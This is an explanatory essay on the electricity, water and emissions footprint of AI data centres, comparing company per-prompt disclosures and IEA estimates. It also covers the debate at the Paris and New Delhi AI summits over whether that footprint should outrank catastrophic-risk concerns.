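Data centres cluster, so their local footprint rarely matches the global average. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office. According to Kauf, companies are building 21 large AI data centres in the United States, and all but two of the sites lie no more than 65 km from a city with 100,000 or more inhabitants. That puts them on networks that already serve many other customers.

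AI sites are also difficult for power grids to supply. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and a site's load can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second.

IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres waiting for grid connections in Britain could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Running nonstop, they would use 438 TWh a year, almost as much as all the world's data centres in 2025. Companies will not build most of them, but the applications delay other projects, as they do in France.

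Data centres do not always raise electricity prices. The IEA points out that where a grid has power to spare, a large and steady customer can help pay for existing plants and lines, and prices may fall. Where supply is tight, someone has to pay for new plants and lines. The effect on prices depends partly on whether regulators charge the data centre or spread the cost over everyone's bills. Some American developers avoid waiting for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

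### What companies disclose per prompt

Google, OpenAI and Mistral all published figures for a single request in the summer of 2025.

| Company | What it measured | Electricity | Water | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2025 | "Average query" to ChatGPT | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 ml | Not given |
| Mistral, July 2025 | 400-token reply, about a page of text | Not given | 45 ml | 1.14 g |
| Google, August 2025 | Median text prompt to Gemini | 0.24 Wh | 0.26 ml | 0.03 g |

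Google explained its method in the most detail. Its engineers counted the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory, idle machines kept in reserve, and overheads such as cooling. Counting only the active AI chips would have given 0.10 Wh per prompt. Google also reported a 33-fold fall in energy per prompt over 12 months, which supports the IEA's claim about efficiency.

Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt leaves out training, images and video. Because it is a median, half of all text prompts use more, and a long agent run could use a thousand times more without changing it. Google's emissions figure is low partly because the company credits itself with the clean electricity it buys under contract. The IEA's figures imply that data centres worldwide emit an average of about 360 grams per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 0.24 Wh would produce 0.09 grams, three times Google's figure.

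OpenAI's figure comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who did not explain what counts as a query or whether the number includes cooling and idle servers. The figure is plausible because it is close to Google's, but nobody outside the company can check it.

Mistral worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME, on a life-cycle analysis of its Large 2 model. They estimated that training and 18 months of use emitted 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and used 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral's water figure for one reply is about 170 times Google's, but the two are not directly comparable. Google counted only the water that cools its data centres, whereas Mistral's analysis also covers water used elsewhere in the life cycle.

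All three companies have since replaced the models they measured. Because efficiency and usage are both changing quickly, the figures are better evidence of roughly what a simple request used in 2025 than of what a typical request uses now.

### ChatGPT's prompts in terawatt-hours

OpenAI's figure is the best one to scale up because it is an average and the company has also disclosed that ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025.

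- 0.34 Wh × 2.5 billion prompts = 850 megawatt-hours a day
- 850 megawatt-hours × 365 days = about 310 gigawatt-hours, or 0.31 TWh a year

This works out to an average draw of 35 megawatts, about a third of that of a typical large AI data centre as described in the New Delhi playbook. Over a year, that is 0.06% of the electricity the world's data centres used in 2025, and under 0.2% of the roughly 175 TWh used by AI-focused sites. Everyone on Earth would have to send about 170 prompts of this size a day to use 175 TWh in a year. The IEA similarly found that simple AI queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced all internet searches.

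Most of the 485 TWh runs email, banking, video streaming and other non-AI services that companies keep on servers. The rest includes energy for training, for other developers' models and for AI that nobody prompts, such as the systems that choose advertisements. The playbook's estimate for training GPT-4, 42.4 gigawatt-hours, equals the energy used by 50 days of ChatGPT prompts at the disclosed rate. Developers also use energy on many experiments that never become products.

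Total electricity use also depends on heavy requests. If one in every hundred of those 2.5 billion prompts became an agent's task using a thousand times as much electricity, the total would be eleven times higher, at 3.4 TWh. Yet 99% of users would notice no difference, and the median electricity use per prompt would stay the same.

People who think the concern is exaggerated can therefore quote 0.34 Wh, while people who want limits on data centres can quote 485 TWh, and both figures can be right. The smaller figure is relevant to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, but it doesn't help a grid operator, who has to supply the whole data centre whatever its servers are doing.

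### The AI Energy Score and the case for mandatory disclosure

Luccioni and her partners tried to work around the companies' lack of disclosure by measuring models' energy use themselves. She then led climate work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models. Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings* (2025) describes the rating system they presented at the Paris summit with Salesforce and the Canadian AI developer Cohere. The system ranked 166 models on ten common tasks, such as generating text, summarising and making images.

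Each model does the same task under the same conditions while the testers record its energy use. It then gets one to five stars, with five for the most efficient models. The testers can run open models without permission, and they included versions of Meta's Llama, Microsoft's Phi, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models. Closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, are ranked only if the developer runs the test in a secure software package and submits the result. Hugging Face acknowledged that it still most needed to test the proprietary models that millions of people use every day.

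The score is a good way to compare models but a poor way to estimate AI's footprint. A laboratory test cannot show how many requests a model receives or how efficiently a company runs it for millions of users at once. The stars also only compare models that do the same task, so a five-star image generator may use far more electricity than a one-star text classifier. But the score can reveal differences between models that company averages hide. When the project tested about 40 open models in December 2025, those with reasoning switched on used 30 times more energy on average than those without it.

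Luccioni argues that governments should make disclosure compulsory. She told Wired in June 2025 that car buyers can find out a car's miles per gallon, but people who use AI every day get no equivalent figure, and that regulators everywhere should treat this as urgent. In a paper that month, she and her co-authors gave an example of what happens without such data. They traced a widely repeated claim, that a ChatGPT query uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search, to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman and a figure for searches that Google published in 2009. In 2026, BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture* repeated the claim and attributed it to the IEA. The claim implies about 3 Wh per query, nine times OpenAI's figure.

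This is a good argument for disclosure, and it applies to both camps, since missing data has made AI look worse here. But a rule that only required companies to publish a number would produce more figures like Google's and Mistral's, which nobody can compare with each other. Governments would first have to decide what to count. Luccioni told BetaKit that some large companies had become more open but that the industry lacked clear standards, and a paper she co-wrote found that researchers define the AI "life cycle" in widely different ways.

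In May 2026 Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly head of AI sustainability at Salesforce, announced the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal. They want to develop reporting standards with companies and advise those that buy AI. The firm would gain business from stricter disclosure, though Luccioni was arguing for it long before the firm existed.

### Water

Estimates of AI's water use can differ tenfold because researchers count different things. Some count only the water that data centres evaporate on site, while others add the water used by the power plants that supply them, mostly for cooling. By the second method, a data centre that evaporates no water may still have a large water footprint. Estimates also differ in whether they measure withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a river or aquifer, or consumption, which is the part that does not return,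 usually because it evaporates.

*Making AI Less Thirsty*, a 2025 paper by Pengfei Li, Shaolei Ren and colleagues in Communications of the ACM, projects that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion, about an eleventh as much. Even the upper withdrawal figure is under 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres that people withdraw each year.

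Data centres use far more water through the electricity they consume than they do on site. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed 66 billion litres on site in 2023 and about 800 billion through their electricity. The off-site figure works out to 4.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, a high rate that includes evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Google's disclosed figure of 0.26 ml for its median prompt is accurate for on-site water, but adding off-site water at this rate would contribute another 1.1 ml, making the total about five times the disclosed figure.

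Alex de Vries-Gao estimated in the journal Patterns that AI systems had a water footprint of 313 to 765 billion litres in 2025. The IEA had earlier estimated that all data centres, including their AI computing, used about 560 billion litres a year. AI cannot use more water than the data centres that house it, so the upper end of de Vries-Gao's range is incompatible with the IEA's figure. De Vries-Gao had to work from company-wide environmental reports because operators do not report AI separately from their other computing.

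Better global totals would still miss most of the problem, because the harm from using water, unlike the harm from emitting CO2, depends on where it happens. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021.

The French industry's figure of 0.0023% is also a share of water withdrawals, which in France include the very large volumes that nuclear plants take from rivers and mostly return. Some of that water cools the reactors that supply the data centres, but the figure does not count it in the data centres' share.

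Operators can save water with closed cooling systems, but these often need more electricity, which may shift the water use to a power plant and add emissions. Location therefore matters a great deal. Researchers led by Fengqi You at Cornell University estimated in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2025 that AI servers in the United States could have a water footprint of 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres a year by 2030. They calculated that better siting, cleaner grids and more efficient operation could together cut this footprint by up to 86% from the worst case.

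## The arguments over giving the footprint a central place

Hardly anyone in the summit debate denies that AI uses a lot of energy. Kratsios (2026), President Trump's science adviser and the leader of the American delegation, called climate an ideological obsession in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, but he also described the energy and material demands of AI infrastructure as "enormous". The dispute is about whether an AI summit should address those demands, and what it would neglect if it did.

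### The case for a central place

Data centres already strain some power grids and water supplies, while the catastrophes that governments discussed at Bletchley Park have not happened. After the Paris summit, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, researchers at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argued in *Expert Comment* for a change of priorities. They called AI's footprint "massive" and wrote that the conflict between AI's energy needs and sustainability gets too little attention in global AI discussions. They welcomed the Paris statement's shift away from "existential threats" (threats to humanity's survival) towards sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work.

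They also distrusted the safety agenda because, they wrote, calls for safety rules often come from large technology companies that would benefit if the rules kept competitors out. Vance had made the same charge in Paris, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had all fought the relevant regulations. A company's motives don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Harms that are already visible are easier to measure and negotiate over, but their visibility doesn't make them larger.

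The footprint is also hard for one country to manage alone. Emissions cross borders, and a data centre in France can make gas plants in Italy run more. Developers can choose where to build, so a government that demands detailed figures on electricity and water may lose investment to one that doesn't. If many governments demanded the same figures, companies would gain less by building elsewhere.

AI summits have achieved something similar before. According to Mowshowitz, every major Western AI developer had published a safety framework of the kind companies promised in Seoul by February 2025. The quality varied (he thought Meta's showed disdain for the whole exercise, and xAI's was a draft). Still, a summit deadline got rival companies to publish the same kind of document within nine months, and no summit has set one for electricity or water.

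### Whether an AI summit is the right place

One reply is that other bodies already do this work. Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and that his government totally rejects global governance of AI. He was speaking about AI in general, but the point fits data centres because local authorities usually decide on building permits and water supply, and national or regional regulators decide who pays for new power lines. The IEA already compiles the statistics, and its director, Fatih Birol, announced a platform where governments and companies will regularly discuss energy and AI, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The UN climate talks deal with emissions.

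Those talks have so far focused more on what AI can do for the climate than on its footprint. At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the organisers made AI a theme of the official Action Agenda and announced an AI Climate Institute. Only a few side events and press conferences dealt with AI's own footprint, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *COP30 Declaration*, co-signed by five Latin American groups. The signatories want governments to include data centres and AI supply chains in their national climate plans.

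Much of the problem is that governments rarely show data centres' share of the power-station emissions they already report. The IEA can't fill the gap without the companies' own figures. AI summits are reasonably well placed to do the narrow job of getting the companies to agree on what to publish.

The main obstacle is that the largest cloud providers and the American government are unwilling to take part. The providers stayed out of the Coalition, and the government is hostile to the whole approach. Müller and Spielkamp wrote after Paris that the debate over AI's own sustainability had entered international politics and was "there to stay". At the AI summits, at least, it has since been reduced to a sentence on efficiency in New Delhi, and Switzerland did not include it in its stated priorities for Geneva.

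### What safety advocates said about Paris

People who worry about catastrophic risk objected because the Paris statement contains none of the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers had aimed for in Seoul.

Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, made the fullest version of the complaint in *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. It accused Macron of turning a safety summit into a showcase for French industry. It reported that the organisers had moved the international scientific report on AI safety to a side event while executives took the main stage. The report was meant to be AI's equivalent of the UN climate panel's assessments. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the statement's omission of catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented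 magnitude".

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that "appeasing words that lack substance" were a step backwards and had led countries not to sign, Davies reported in *'Devoid of any meaning'*. His institute had urged governments not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. His explanation fits Britain's stated reasons fairly well but not the American ones, since Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety.

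Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who chaired the scientific report, said AI's major risks were close enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used nearly the same words. He argued that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda: keeping democracies ahead in AI, security risks and economic disruption. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans, which went further than anything in the Paris statement.

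None of these three blamed the attention given to the environment. Bengio praised the discussions about environmental innovation but thought their promise depended on dealing with AI's risks. Amodei did not mention the footprint. Transformer came closest to making the connection when it contrasted officials promoting non-binding commitments to study AI's environmental impact with Amodei's forecast of human-level AI.

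### Whether the footprint pushed safety aside

Some evidence suggests that it did. According to a post by the scholar Kate Crawford, quoted by Mowshowitz, Bouverot opened the summit with three issues: sustainability, jobs and public infrastructure. She chose those themes and called a fourth "science fiction". Tasioulas and his colleagues saw the same shift and approved of it.

But other pressures explain more of what happened. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the political theorist Rob Reich attributed the move away from safety to three forces, none of them environmental: France's ambition to compete in AI, the campaign for open-source models, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which intensified geopolitical competition. OpenAI executives said that government leaders they met in private cared more about getting huge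 data centres built in their countries than about safety, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*. OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it wants to build such data centres, but Macron's speech that week supports its executives' account.

Environmental campaigners accused the Paris summit of greenwashing, which suggests that the footprint had not taken safety's place. Nicolás Grossman of the Global Center on AI Governance also thought the summit had missed an opportunity, in his case to address global inequality, according to New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025). If everyone who wanted firmer commitments felt neglected, the summit more likely benefited those who came for investment.

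The summits before and after Paris support the same conclusion. In Seoul, ministers covered both subjects in one statement. In New Delhi, catastrophic risk did not regain the place it had held at Bletchley Park, even though the footprint lost most of its space.

They also share an opponent in the US government. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, claimed that the United States had barred the Paris statement from mentioning AI's environmental cost, existential risk or the United Nations. He gave no source, and much of the claim is contradicted by the final text, which refers to the United Nations and has a paragraph on AI and energy. American hostility to environmental and safety concerns is easier to document a year later, when Kratsios argued in New Delhi that "risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" become excuses for centralised control. He then said that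 focusing on safety and speculative risks holds back competition and developing countries.

A declaration can cover both subjects with little added length. But leaders' time and diplomatic effort are limited, and if negotiators can win only one contested commitment from Washington, they have to choose. Even then, the two causes could share some of the groundwork. A data centre's power supply limits how much computing it can do, so the energy figures that climate researchers want would also help officials who want to know where companies could train the most powerful models.

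### Altman in New Delhi

Sam Altman gave the best-known defence of AI's energy use on 20 February 2026, in an Indian Express interview in New Delhi during the summit week. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Anant Goenka, who runs the newspaper group, asked him about claims that one ChatGPT query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges. By OpenAI's own figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query, one phone charge would power more than 40 queries.

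Altman called concerns about AI's water use "totally fake" and said the claim that each query takes 17 gallons was "completely untrue, totally insane", Ammon News reported in *Sam Altman would like remind you that humans use a lot of energy, too*. He said water had been a real issue when data centres used evaporative cooling, but that OpenAI had given it up.

He was right about the 17 gallons. That is about 64 litres, some 200,000 times OpenAI's published figure. But it doesn't follow that concern about water is fake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, cites a report by the water technology company Xylem and the research firm Global Water Intelligence, which found that 56% of the world's data centres still use evaporative cooling in some form. The same report projects that AI's annual water use will grow by about 30 trillion litres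 by 2050, and most of that growth comes from making chips. Altman's answer covered neither chip factories nor power stations. (Xylem sells water equipment, so it has its own reasons to expect a large problem.)

On electricity, Altman said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", citing about 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time, as well as the evolution of the 100 billion people who came before. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI had probably already caught up on that measure.

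The arithmetic supports his comparison more than his critics allowed. A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 17 megawatt-hours over 20 years. Training GPT-4 used an estimated 42.4 gigawatt-hours, as much as the food for 2,500 such people, and the finished model served many millions. At 0.34 watt-hours, an answer uses as much energy as a human body, which runs on roughly 100 watts, uses in 12 seconds, and most people need longer than that to write a paragraph.

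The trouble with comparing a chatbot's energy use to a person's is that the person has to eat either way. If a chatbot does an hour of someone's work, the data centre's electricity is added to the energy in that person's food. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, also objected to the comparison, but because he did not want to see technology equated with human beings.

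Altman himself conceded that it was "fair" to worry about energy consumption, "not per query, but in total", because the world now uses so much AI. The total is also what matters most for a summit. His remedy was to move very quickly to nuclear, wind and solar power. He and the environmental campaigners agree that the total is a problem but disagree about whether to limit demand or build more supply.

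### Whether AI will repay its emissions

Other defenders of growth go further and argue that AI will prevent more emissions than it causes. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made an early version of this argument in October 2024, when he said that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it", Business Insider reported. The month before, Altman had listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs he expected from AI.

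In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus pointed out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. Schmidt's reasoning is also weak because missing a climate goal doesn't make further emissions harmless, as each additional tonne adds to the warming. Elsayed-Ali (2025) countered the optimism by noting that Google's emissions had risen by 48% and Microsoft's by 29%.

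The IEA made a more careful version of this argument in 2025, when it wrote that if the energy sector adopted AI widely, the emissions saved could be far larger than those from data centres. Its 2026 study estimates the potential energy savings at 13.5 exajoules (3,750 terawatt-hours) a year by 2035. That is as much as Indonesia uses today and about four times what the agency expects all data centres to use in 2030. Some of the tools already work. In Europe, one AI system adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings and can free up 2 gigawatts when the grid is short of power. In Chile, better wind forecasts let operators waste less wind power.

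Data centres are already drawing power, but the savings depend on energy companies using these tools. Spencer and Singh found that most successes so far are individual cases. Companies told the IEA that their biggest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. Many utilities also earn a regulated return on what they build, so they prefer new power lines to software that might make the lines unnecessary. The IEA expects AI in the energy sector to remain limited to small pilot projects unless policy changes.

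Even the full 13.5 exajoules would be only 3% of the world's energy consumption. The IEA also estimates that if AI speeds up economic growth, global energy demand could be 1 to 4% higher in 2035 than it would otherwise be. That could cancel the savings entirely. (People would at least be richer.)

Critics add that the kinds of AI that save energy are mostly different from the kinds that use the most. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a study that campaign groups released just before the New Delhi summit, examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Most concerned older, narrower kinds of machine learning. Joshi found no case in which a consumer chatbot or image generator had led to substantial, verifiable cuts in emissions. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. He traced one of the most repeated claims, Google's statement that AI could cut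 global emissions by 5 to 10% by 2030, to a blog post by a consulting firm, which had extrapolated from its experience with clients.

Stand.earth's *Report exposes Big Tech's AI climate hoax* (2026) turned these results into the headline that 74% of the claims are "unproven". That overstates the results, since a claim can be true without citing an academic paper. But the distinction between types of AI is sound, and Spencer and Singh also make it. They say that models built for science or for running a power grid typically use many orders of magnitude less energy than the large general models behind most of the growth. The two types overlap, because techniques from generative AI have improved materials research and energy researchers increasingly use the large models. Still, a government could support the specialised models without accepting every data centre built for the general ones.

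AI companies can also speed up clean energy by paying for it. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and data centre operators' conditional agreements for planned small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in a year. This is probably the strongest part of the growth case today, because it doesn't depend on future discoveries. But the reactors won't start before about 2030, and some developers in the industry are building gas plants in the meantime.

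### Cheap access, computing power and local costs

Governments and campaigners in poorer countries make three arguments about the footprint, and these pull in different directions.

India's government treats efficiency mainly as a way to make access to AI cheaper. At the Paris summit, which he co-chaired, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that sustainable AI required models that are efficient in size, data needs and resource use, as well as clean power. He noted that the human brain writes poetry and designs spaceships on less power than most light bulbs. A small company or a rural clinic can afford a model that runs on modest hardware, though cheaper access also means more use. According to Brookings, many panellists in New Delhi likewise favoured AI for particular national needs over building large general models from scratch.

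A separate demand is for a fair share of computing power. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute told Davies that Paris should have discussed access to computing for small and medium-sized countries, especially in the Global South. This conflicts with the caps on data centres that some environmental groups want. A global cap at today's level would lock in the lead of the United States and China. Poorer countries have long made a similar objection to a uniform limit on emissions. In New Delhi, Kratsios offered American loans and development funds to help poorer countries buy American AI systems. That would give them computing power sooner, but it would also make them long-term customers.

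The Latin American groups at COP30 object that their regions would bear the burden. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation declaration, they list the demands on minerals, land and fresh water, and warn that developing countries will plan their energy transition around a few foreign technology companies. They want accounting of the footprint to cover the whole life cycle, from mining to electronic waste. Their case is stronger on mining than on data centres, most of which, the groups acknowledge, are in the United States, China and Europe.

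That is changing as developers look for new sites. In February 2026, residents of Johor, a Malaysian state that has become one of the world's largest data centre hubs, protested against the industry's water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. India faces a similar risk. The reservoirs of Chennai, one of its main data centre cities, almost dried up in 2019.

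National governments don't necessarily speak for the people who live near data centres. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance observed in New America's collection that India had used the Paris summit to present itself, indirectly, as the representative of the Global South. A government that wants more computing power has reason to play down a data centre's effect on a city's water, and the people of Johor or Chennai have no seat at the summit.
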